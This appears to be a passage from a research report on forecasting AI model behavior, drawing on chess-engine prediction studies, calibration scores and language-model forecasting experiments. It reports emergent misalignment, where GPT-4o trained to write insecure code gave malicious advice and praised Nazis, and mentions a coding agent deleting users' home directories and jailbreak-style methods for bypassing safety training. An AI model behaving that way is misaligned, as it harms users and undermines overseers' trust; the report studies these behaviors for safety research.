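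A median doesn't show whether a forecaster was overconfident, because it leaves out how wide a range they considered. The survey also collected probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so these medians have a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge calibration, and resolution can't be measured when every outcome is the same. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a new round of the survey, which nobody can grade in full until the year ends.

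### Forecasting whether a research idea will work

Forecasters can extrapolate benchmark scores from a trend, but they usually have no trend to use when predicting how well a new training or prompting method will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in natural language processing which of two published ideas had beaten the other on more benchmarks. The two ideas might be, for example, different ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. The study used 45 pairs of ideas on five topics, with five researchers for each topic.

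The human experts' majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%). A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 other comparisons and given a search tool for papers was right on 29 (64.4%). If the two made unrelated errors, a lead of seven pairs is only about 1.5 standard errors. The trained system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, but the experts didn't attempt the full set.

The experts barely agreed with each other. Each matched their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected from five people tossing coins. Since they gave no probabilities, we can't tell whether they were overconfident, but their accuracy, near 50%, suggests they had little resolution on these pairs.

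Wen and colleagues also report that models without the special training did no better than guessing. This comparison understates how well the models did, because they had to answer each question twice, with the ideas in both orders, and got credit only if both answers were right. A model that picked at random each time would have scored 25%, whereas the untrained GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%.

Newer models show some skill at a related task, predicting how much a proposed change would alter the score of a machine-learning program. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five models and no people, comparing the models' predictions with 269 actual results on eight tasks.

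| Forecaster | R² | Slope of predictions against results | Slope of results against predictions | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

R² here is the squared correlation, so it doesn't penalize forecasts that are all too large or too small by the same factor. The share of directions predicted correctly may somewhat overstate how well the models forecast. In half the cases, the researchers had asked for changes that would lower the score, and a forecaster may recognize that intention.

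Bansal and colleagues conclude from the first set of slopes that every model underestimates the size of large changes. For example, when a result was twice the typical spread, Opus 5.5 had predicted only about 1.2 times that spread. But this doesn't mean the forecasts are too conservative. A forecaster with incomplete information can't predict the full size of an extreme result, so even perfectly calibrated predictions would have a slope equal to their R², which is less than 1.

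Calibration is the reverse relationship, meaning what happened on average after a given prediction. The two slopes multiply to R², so the calibration slope, shown in the fourth column, is R² divided by the published slope. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 point, the actual change averaged about 0.8. All five models were overconfident in this way, so shrinking their predictions would have made them more accurate. It wouldn't improve Kimi K3's sorting, which is its main weakness.

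Both studies are about forecasting how well a method or program will score once someone has built it, so they bear only indirectly on predicting a model's actions. An expert who could pick the better training method every time might still not know whether the resulting agent will ask before deleting a file.

### Asking researchers before publication

A survey about a new behavior addresses that question more directly. In early 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

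Before publishing their findings on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans and his colleagues mixed their real results into a long list of other plausible ones and asked researchers how surprising each would be. Respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the models' mentions of Hitler and hostility to humans, according to the team's account reprinted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* describes this as a pre-registered survey of experts who failed to predict the result. Evans called it a "little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the behavior.

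Hiding the real results protects against hindsight bias, because respondents can't claim afterward that they expected them. But a rating of surprise isn't a probability, so it can't be scored as a forecast. An expert who gives each of 20 rival results a 5% chance will be surprised whatever happens, as in Yudkowsky's example of Kasparov's 37 moves. Researchers are also more likely to run such a survey when their result has already surprised them, so experts are probably wrong less often than they are in the known cases.

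A better survey would ask experts for the probability of every result on the list, and the researchers would run all the experiments, including the dull ones. They could then measure the experts' calibration and resolution separately.

Experiments on weaker models might not have helped the experts much. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* reports very low levels of the effect in GPT-3.5, almost none in GPT-4o-mini, and more in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* later reported the effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, using different training data. Researchers could therefore have seen the effect in a small model, but only if they already knew which data to try.

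## How accuracy changes as the capability gap widens

The researchers who failed to foresee emergent misalignment knew far more about machine learning than their target, GPT-4o. When the target is better at the task than the forecaster, there is another reason to expect bad forecasts. The best-known argument for this comes from chess.

### Vinge's principle

The argument is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, applies it to any domain too complicated for perfect play. In such a domain, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The entry's example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997:

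1. Suppose you could name Deep Blue's move in every position.
2. You could then sit down at a board and play those moves yourself.
3. You would play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. So if you are the weaker player, there must be positions in which you can't name its move.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because there may be very few such positions. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who develops statistical tests for cheating at chess, notes in *Skill and Prediction and Cheating at Chess* (2009) that a single blunder in 200 moves can lose a player one game in five. Suppose someone predicts a champion's move correctly 199 times out of 200, and the remaining prediction is a blunder. If they played the moves they predicted, they would score about 40% instead of 50% against opponents of the champion's strength, a difference of about 70 rating points. They would be the weaker player,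 as Vinge's principle requires, even though their forecasts are 99.5% accurate.

The principle implies only that a weaker forecaster will miss some of the moves that make the target stronger, so it sets no useful limit on average accuracy.

### Ways around the principle

Extra time can make up for lower skill. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) estimates that the quality of play drops by about 240 rating points in rapid chess (15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move) and by 575 in blitz (3 minutes plus 2 seconds). A player rated 2200 with hours to think therefore plays about as well as one rated 2775 does at blitz, and Vinge's principle doesn't rule out the 2200 player predicting every one of the 2775 player's blitz moves.

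Regan warned in 2009 that a $50 program on an ordinary laptop was enough to cheat at the highest level of chess. Someone with that program can also use it to forecast a grandmaster's moves. The capability gap therefore has to be measured between the target and the forecaster together with their tools, including any frontier model they can query.

Access to the target itself removes the problem in theory. A reader commenting on Arbital's page objects that anyone could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its computations on paper, but concedes that this would take too long. In an example from Regan's 2009 talk, the chess program Toga II examined 404 million possibilities in one position in about seven minutes. Someone who checked one per second without sleeping would need almost 13 years.

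Anyone who has a language model's weights (the numbers that define its network) can run a copy and read off the probabilities of its answers. But this requires the exact input, which in a long task depends on what the model finds along the way.

Finally, the argument doesn't apply to behavior that takes no skill, such as a coding agent's habit of asking before it deletes a file. Even in chess, a beginner can predict a grandmaster's next move if it is the only legal one.

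### Usable information

A forecaster can have a target's weights and still be unable to forecast with them. Standard information theory doesn't account for this. If a chess program always plays the same move in the same position, its code and the position together leave no uncertainty about that move. Yet the code may be useless as evidence to someone who can't run it.

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, therefore define information relative to what a forecaster can compute. Let V be the set of forecasting rules that the forecaster is able to apply, X the evidence and Y the outcome. The best average log score that any rule f in V can reach after seeing X is

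H_V(Y | X) = min E[−log₂ f(Y | X)].

Let H_V(Y) be the best average log score that a rule in V can reach without seeing X. The usable information in X is the improvement:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Suppose an engine captures a piece in 25% of positions. Without seeing the position, a forecaster can't get an average log score below 0.81 bits when predicting whether the engine will capture next. A beginner who sees the position might reduce this to 0.70 bits, a master might reduce it to 0.45, and someone who can run the engine might reduce it to zero. The same positions therefore contain 0.11 bits of usable information for the beginner, 0.36 for the master and 0.81 for the person with the engine.

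Unlike ordinary information, usable information can increase through computation. A model's explanation can therefore help a reader who already has the prompt and the weights, because the reader could have worked out its contents in principle but not in practice.

If one forecaster can apply every rule that another can, and more, its best possible score is at least as good as the other's. But a real forecaster may not choose the best rule available to it, so a more capable forecaster can still do worse. The definition of usable information also doesn't imply that it shrinks as the target gets stronger. For example, a player who chooses legal moves at random is very weak, but no forecaster can do better than assign equal probability to each legal move.

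### Forecasting moves and forecasting results

Yudkowsky imagines a chess machine that uses his own predictions of Kasparov's play. In each position, he assigns a probability to every move Kasparov might make, and the machine draws its move at random from those probabilities. Yudkowsky's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for Kasparov and the machine, but he expects to lose to Kasparov and beat the machine.

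The contrast is clearest after a surprising move. If Kasparov plays a move to which Yudkowsky gave a 1% chance, Kasparov has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed, so Yudkowsky's prospects look worse. If the machine plays the same move, the random draw has probably produced a bad one, so Yudkowsky's prospects improve.

A weak player forecasting Kasparov's moves often can't tell a terrible move from a brilliant sacrifice, and has to leave some probability on both. The machine could therefore play terrible moves that Kasparov would never play, even though a good forecaster would give them practically no probability.

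A little misplaced probability is enough to ruin the machine's game. Suppose the forecast puts a total of 2% on losing blunders in each position, and Kasparov never makes one. Over 40 moves sampled from that forecast, the machine has a 55% chance of blundering at least once. Yet the misplaced 2% adds only 0.03 bits per move to the forecaster's log score, which would be hard to notice even if the average score were as low as 2 bits.

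Forecasts of moves and forecasts of results therefore need separate scores. A forecaster who predicts an AI agent's success by simulating it one step at a time will go wrong in the same way as the lottery machine. If each simulated step includes a 2% chance of a fatal error that the real agent wouldn't make, the simulated agent will fail more than half of its 40-step jobs. It is better to ask the forecaster directly for the chance of success.

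In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives an example of predicting a result without predicting the steps. A friend is driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you can confidently predict that you will arrive. To predict your arrival, you need to know that your friend wants to get you there, plans well enough, and knows the city.

Knowing that an agent is capable helps you predict only the results it is aiming at. If a friend drives well, you can expect them to reach the airport, but you still can't tell which streets they will take or whether a stone will hit the windshield. Similarly, as a coding agent becomes more capable, it may become easier to predict whether the tests will pass, but no easier to predict whether unrelated files will be lost along the way. GPT-5.6's deletion of home directories was a side effect of this kind.

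In chess, results become easier to forecast as the gap between the two players widens. The rating formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 76% with a 200-point advantage and 91% with a 400-point advantage. If we ignore draws, the best possible log score for a forecast of the winner improves from 1 bit for equal players to 0.80 bits at a 200-point gap and 0.44 bits at a 400-point gap.

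However, the forecast can only be accurate if the ratings are. In the blog post *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023), Regan discusses Velpula Sarayu, a young Indian player whose official rating of 1845 was badly out of date after the pandemic. Regan estimated her strength at 2398. Against an opponent rated 2400, her expected score would be 4% based on the official rating and 50% based on Regan's estimate. A benchmark score from before an AI model's latest update could mislead a forecaster in the same way.

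### How often players choose the engine's move

Chess provides a rough measure of how well people of different strengths could predict a strong player. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) compared human players' moves with the first choice of Rybka 3, then a leading engine. Each group contained at least 5,000 moves from games between players with nearly equal ratings. The paper left out the first eight turns of every game and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. The table shows some of the results for games from 2006 to 2009.

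| Players' rating | Chose the engine's first move |
|---|---|
| 1600 | 42.9% |
| 1800 | 45.4% |
| 2000 | 46.1% |
| 2200 | 48.3% |
| 2400 | 51.8% |
| 2600 | 54.2% |
| 2700 | 56.3% |

At the search depth used, the engine's strength was about 2650 to 2700, so players about as strong as the engine chose a different move from it 44% of the time. Players rated 1,100 points lower chose a different move 57% of the time, although by the rating formula they would score only about one point in 560 games against someone rated 2700. The rate of disagreement rises by only about 1.2 percentage points for each 100-point drop in rating.

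So most of the disagreement with the engine isn't due to a difference in strength. Many positions offer several moves of nearly equal value, and equally good players choose differently among them. Major engines agree with each other only about 75% of the time, according to University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), notes from a seminar on chess statistics. Being as skilled as the target is therefore not enough to predict its moves.

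These players were choosing the move they thought was best, not trying to predict Rybka. A forecaster who had studied Rybka's habits could do better, and one who stated probabilities could get credit for spreading them over several good moves. The mix of positions also affects how often players match an engine. Regan pointed out in a 2009 talk that they match it more often under a forcing attack, when few moves avoid a lost position.

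The shape of the curve also depends on how strength is measured. *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* reports that the match rate rises almost in a straight line between ratings of 1600 and 2700, but the line bends when the data cover 1000 to 2800. The statistician Jeff Sonas had proposed compressing official ratings of 1000 to 2000 into the range 1400 to 2000, because they had become stretched. Regan finds that this correction would make the line almost straight again, so the bend may come from the rating scale rather than from chess skill itself. AI benchmark indexes are much newer than chess ratings, so the shape of any curve plotted against one is at least as doubtful.

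### Predicting a weaker player

A stronger player can still be bad at predicting a weaker one. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) measured how often chess engines choose the moves that people actually played. A strong version of the engine Leela matched 40% of human moves, whether the people were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The version that matched best reached 46%. An engine looks for the best move, and that doesn't reveal which mistakes a player rated 1100 will make.

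Regan gives an example from game five of the 2008 world championship match, which Kramnik lost to Anand. Before Kramnik's 29th move, the chess engine Toga II ranked capturing a pawn with the knight first in searches up to 15 half-moves deep, and rated White almost a pawn ahead. At 16 half-moves, it found a reply that left White more than a pawn behind. Kramnik made the capture, so the engine's shallower searches would have predicted his move correctly and the deeper search would have missed it.

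Regan and Haworth's model handles this by adding a description of human error to the engine's judgment. It starts with how much worse each move is than the best one, according to the engine, after an adjustment for how far ahead either side is. If that difference is δ, the model computes

y = exp(−(δ/s)ᶜ)

and gives the move a probability of p^(1/y), where p is the probability of the best move. The value of p is whatever makes all the probabilities add up to 1. The number s describes how finely a player can tell good moves from slightly worse ones, and c describes how reliably the player avoids bad ones. Both come from data on players with a given rating.

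Suppose only two moves are possible and one is worse by 0.2 pawns after the adjustment. The model gives the better move a probability of 75% with the values for a 2700-rated player and 68% with those for a 1600-rated player. Averaged over each group's games, its forecast of how often players would choose the engine's top move was within about 1.5 percentage points of the actual rate. That shows good calibration for whole groups, but not how well the model predicts individual moves.

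### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

A forecaster can also learn to predict a stronger target without becoming its equal. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that taught itself chess to a superhuman level. They searched its network for patterns of activity that correspond to chess ideas and lead to a plan lasting several moves. They kept an idea only if they could teach it to another AI system and it contained something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

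Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these ideas. In one position, most players would take a pawn with the rook, on the side of the board where the fighting was. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's choices in example positions, the grandmasters found its moves more often.

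This result fits Vinge's principle, because in this study learning to predict AlphaZero's moves was the same thing as learning to play better. It also shows that the capability gap alone doesn't determine accuracy, since a little study improved the forecasts while AlphaZero stayed far stronger. But only four grandmasters took part. The researchers had also selected teachable ideas, so the grandmasters may have gained much less on AlphaZero's other surprising moves.

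### Estimating the ability of stronger models

One study of language models, *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), directly examines how forecast error changes with the capability gap, though it forecasts models' capability rather than their behavior. When every new model gets nearly full marks on a benchmark, the scores no longer show which model is best. The study tested whether the way models solve easy tasks can be used to predict how well they will do on hard ones.

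The researchers tested forecasting methods on 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026. For each period, they used seven or eight models from the previous half-year as references. They called a task easy if the three best reference models had all solved it. Each method received only correct solutions to easy tasks and estimated the target's ability on the remaining tasks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The table gives the average squared error on the study's ability scale.

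| Method | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Average ability of the reference models | 1.37 |
| Numerical summary of each solution's text (embedding) | 1.01 |
| A judge model scores each solution separately | 1.01 |
| Simple features such as length | 0.86 |
| A judge model compares two solutions at a time | 0.26 |

The error of the pairwise comparisons stayed about the same however far the target was above the strongest reference model. The slopes of error against distance in the four subjects were between −0.12 and 0.10, and none was clearly different from zero. For every other method, the error grew with distance.

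Some of that growth is automatic. If a forecast is always the average of the reference models, its squared error is 1 for a target one unit above that average and 4 for a target two units above it. Any method whose estimates stay too close to the reference models will show a similar pattern. Comparing solutions directly may avoid this, because a target's solution can beat all the reference solutions by enough to show that the target is beyond their range. With 16 targets, however, a moderate slope could easily go unnoticed.

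The distance in this study runs from the target to the best reference model, so it also isn't the usual capability gap between the target and the forecaster, which here is the judge. The researchers checked that the result didn't depend on their choice of judge, but did not plot error against how much weaker the judge was than the target.

A change in the kind of model increased forecast error far more than a wider capability gap did. In early 2025, developers released the first models in the study that reason at length before answering. The judges underestimated the mathematical ability of five such models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The average squared error was 6.20 for these models and 0.24 for three models of the older kind from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text reduced the error for the new models only to 3.37. A forecaster that has predicted steady improvements well can still fail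 when developers change how models work.

### Are more capable models more coherent?

More capable targets may also be easier to predict, because their decisions are more consistent with one another. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Smolin and Wilder, tests this on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model judged 500 cases in each of three settings: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

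For every case, the researchers asked 16 differently worded questions. Some asked for a probability, some for a decision, and some for a decision under stated conditions, such as a bet at given odds. The researchers then used a statistical model to try to explain all the answers about a case with a single number, the probability the AI model seems to assign to the event. To test this, they inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

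These predictions were good for the most capable models and got worse roughly in line with declining general ability. For the strongest models, they still explained about 60% to 80% of the variation on types of question and settings that the statistical model had not seen. Predicting weaker models required more examples from the same setting. Weaker models also tended to answer differently when the same choice appeared as a bet instead of a probability threshold.

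Coherence of this kind would be very useful in a coding agent. Suppose an agent estimates a 12% chance that a file is the only copy, and it is instructed to ask whenever that chance is above 5%. If the agent is coherent, a forecaster who knows those two numbers can predict that it will ask, even if they couldn't do the agent's job.

But the study's forecaster is a formula fitted to hundreds of the target's own answers, and the decisions are simple choices between two options, so the study doesn't show that weak forecasters can predict strong models in general. The researchers also sampled every answer with some randomness and did not separate that noise from real inconsistency, so some of the weaker models may only have been more erratic. In two models the researchers examined more closely, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from which line of reasoning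 the model happened to write first.

Highly capable models can still be inconsistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested the chess engine Leela on pairs of positions whose evaluations should agree, such as a position and its mirror image, or the positions before and after the only legal move. Leela plays far better than any human, but its evaluations of some pairs contradicted each other. A forecaster who assumed Leela was consistent would sometimes have been wrong.

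### When abler forecasters do worse

The gap can also change because the forecaster improves, but a more capable forecaster isn't more accurate on every question. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) had about 30 language models continue series of numbers. The series came from epidemics, prices and a strategy game rather than AI behavior, but the results show how general ability can cause forecasting errors.

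Each model gave five percentiles of its probability distribution, from the 10th to the 90th, and Merrill and colleagues scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score. They then correlated the models' scores with a general capability index. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models forecast better.

| Series | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Measles in US states, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
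| Measles in US states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Simulated epidemics that an intervention stops | −0.62 |
| Steady growth with the same kind of drop | +0.61 |
| US house prices from the end of 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |

More capable models did worse than weaker ones when a series grew at an accelerating rate and then reversed. They detected the acceleration and extrapolated it, which pushed their 90th percentile forecasts far too high. When growth was steady, their errors were small and they outperformed the weaker models, as usual.

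Giving the models more context didn't reliably solve the problem. When they were told that a series showed COVID-19 cases in a named country, the more capable models again forecast better than the weaker ones, but similar information about hyperinflation made no difference. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, wrote that a currency reform could stop the inflation, but still followed the trend and gave percentiles around seven million times the actual result.

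The Brier score did not reveal the problem. On the strategy game, more capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions but made worse forecasts of quantities in the same worlds. Suppose two forecasters each give a 90% chance that the number of cases will be "more than 100", and the number then falls to 200. Both get a Brier score of 0.01, even if one put the 90th percentile at 2,000 and the other at two million.

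The same thing could happen with AI behavior. If cases of a new kind of misbehavior double every week as users discover a feature, a capable forecaster may extend the trend and overlook that the developer will probably fix the problem. A developer who needs to know how many cases to expect should therefore grade forecasts of that number, as well as forecasts of whether it will pass a threshold.

### A design that would isolate the effect of the gap

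To measure the effect of the capability gap, a researcher should first keep the target model fixed and vary the forecaster. If all the forecasters answer the same questions with the same information, the noise floor is the same for each of them and cancels out in any comparison between them.

Next, the researcher keeps the forecaster fixed and varies the target. The noise floor differs between targets, and ignoring it can reverse the result. Suppose a weak model asks before deleting files in 60% of runs, at random, and the forecaster knows this rate exactly. The forecaster's average log score is 0.97 bits, the best score possible for this target. A strong model always makes the same decision for a given folder, but the forecaster predicts that decision with 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time. The average log score is now 0.81 bits. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster appears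 to predict the strong model better. Subtracting each target's noise floor reverses the ranking, leaving an excess of 0 bits for the weak model and 0.81 bits per folder for the strong one.

To test whether accuracy depends on the capability gap itself, a researcher needs several forecasters to each predict several targets. Varying only the forecaster or only the target isn't enough. A stronger target might raise the loss because it is hard for every forecaster to predict, including those stronger than the target. If only the gap matters, a forecaster rated 1200 should predict a target rated 1600 as well as a forecaster rated 1600 predicts a target rated 2000.

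The grid should also include models from different families, because similar models may predict each other well for reasons unrelated to ability. When Llama 3.1 70B and the generally stronger GPT-4o were both trained on Llama's behavior, Llama predicted that behavior better. All forecasters also need the same training, because small specialist models trained on a target have beaten frontier models at forecasting it. Results should separate questions that draw on the target's skill from questions that don't, and predictions of actions from predictions of final outcomes.

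Several studies contain parts of this design.

| Study | Forecasters | Targets | Noise floor | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regan and Haworth | Players rated 1600 to 2700 | One engine | Close to zero | Players chose moves and made no forecasts |
| *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* | Engines of many strengths | Human players of several ratings | Not removed | Engines chose moves and made no forecasts |
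| Levy and colleagues | Trained specialists and two frontier models | Two small models | Estimated from ten reruns | No target stronger than the frontier forecasters |
| Mayne and colleagues | Five models | 18 models | Estimated for two targets | Accuracy only, and averaged over the forecasters |
| *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* | One statistical method | Nine models | Not removed | Simple decisions only |
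| *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* | Several methods | 16 models | Not applicable | Forecasts ability, not actions |

None of these studies meets the whole design, and together they don't establish a general curve or even its direction. In chess, players further below the engine choose its move less often. In the tests by Mayne and colleagues, the same five forecasters, without any explanations, predicted Qwen 3 32B better than the much less capable Qwen 3 0.6B. This could be because larger models are more coherent, are less random, or think more like the forecasters. We can't tell which without a noise floor for every target.

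Mayne and colleagues' data come closest to what is needed because all five forecasters predicted all 18 targets. The experiment would be a proper grid if it also included separate results for each forecaster-target pair, probabilities instead of single guesses, and enough reruns to estimate each target's noise floor.

Testing the method first on chess engines would take few resources. Regan proposed in 2009 to measure an engine's strength at different search depths by playing the versions against each other. The shallower versions could also forecast the deeper ones by stating probabilities for their moves. If an engine always plays the same move in the same position, the noise floor is zero, so all of the loss would come from the forecaster's errors. The resulting curve would apply only to moves that depend on skill, and forecasts of a coding agent's habit of asking for permission might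 follow a completely different curve.
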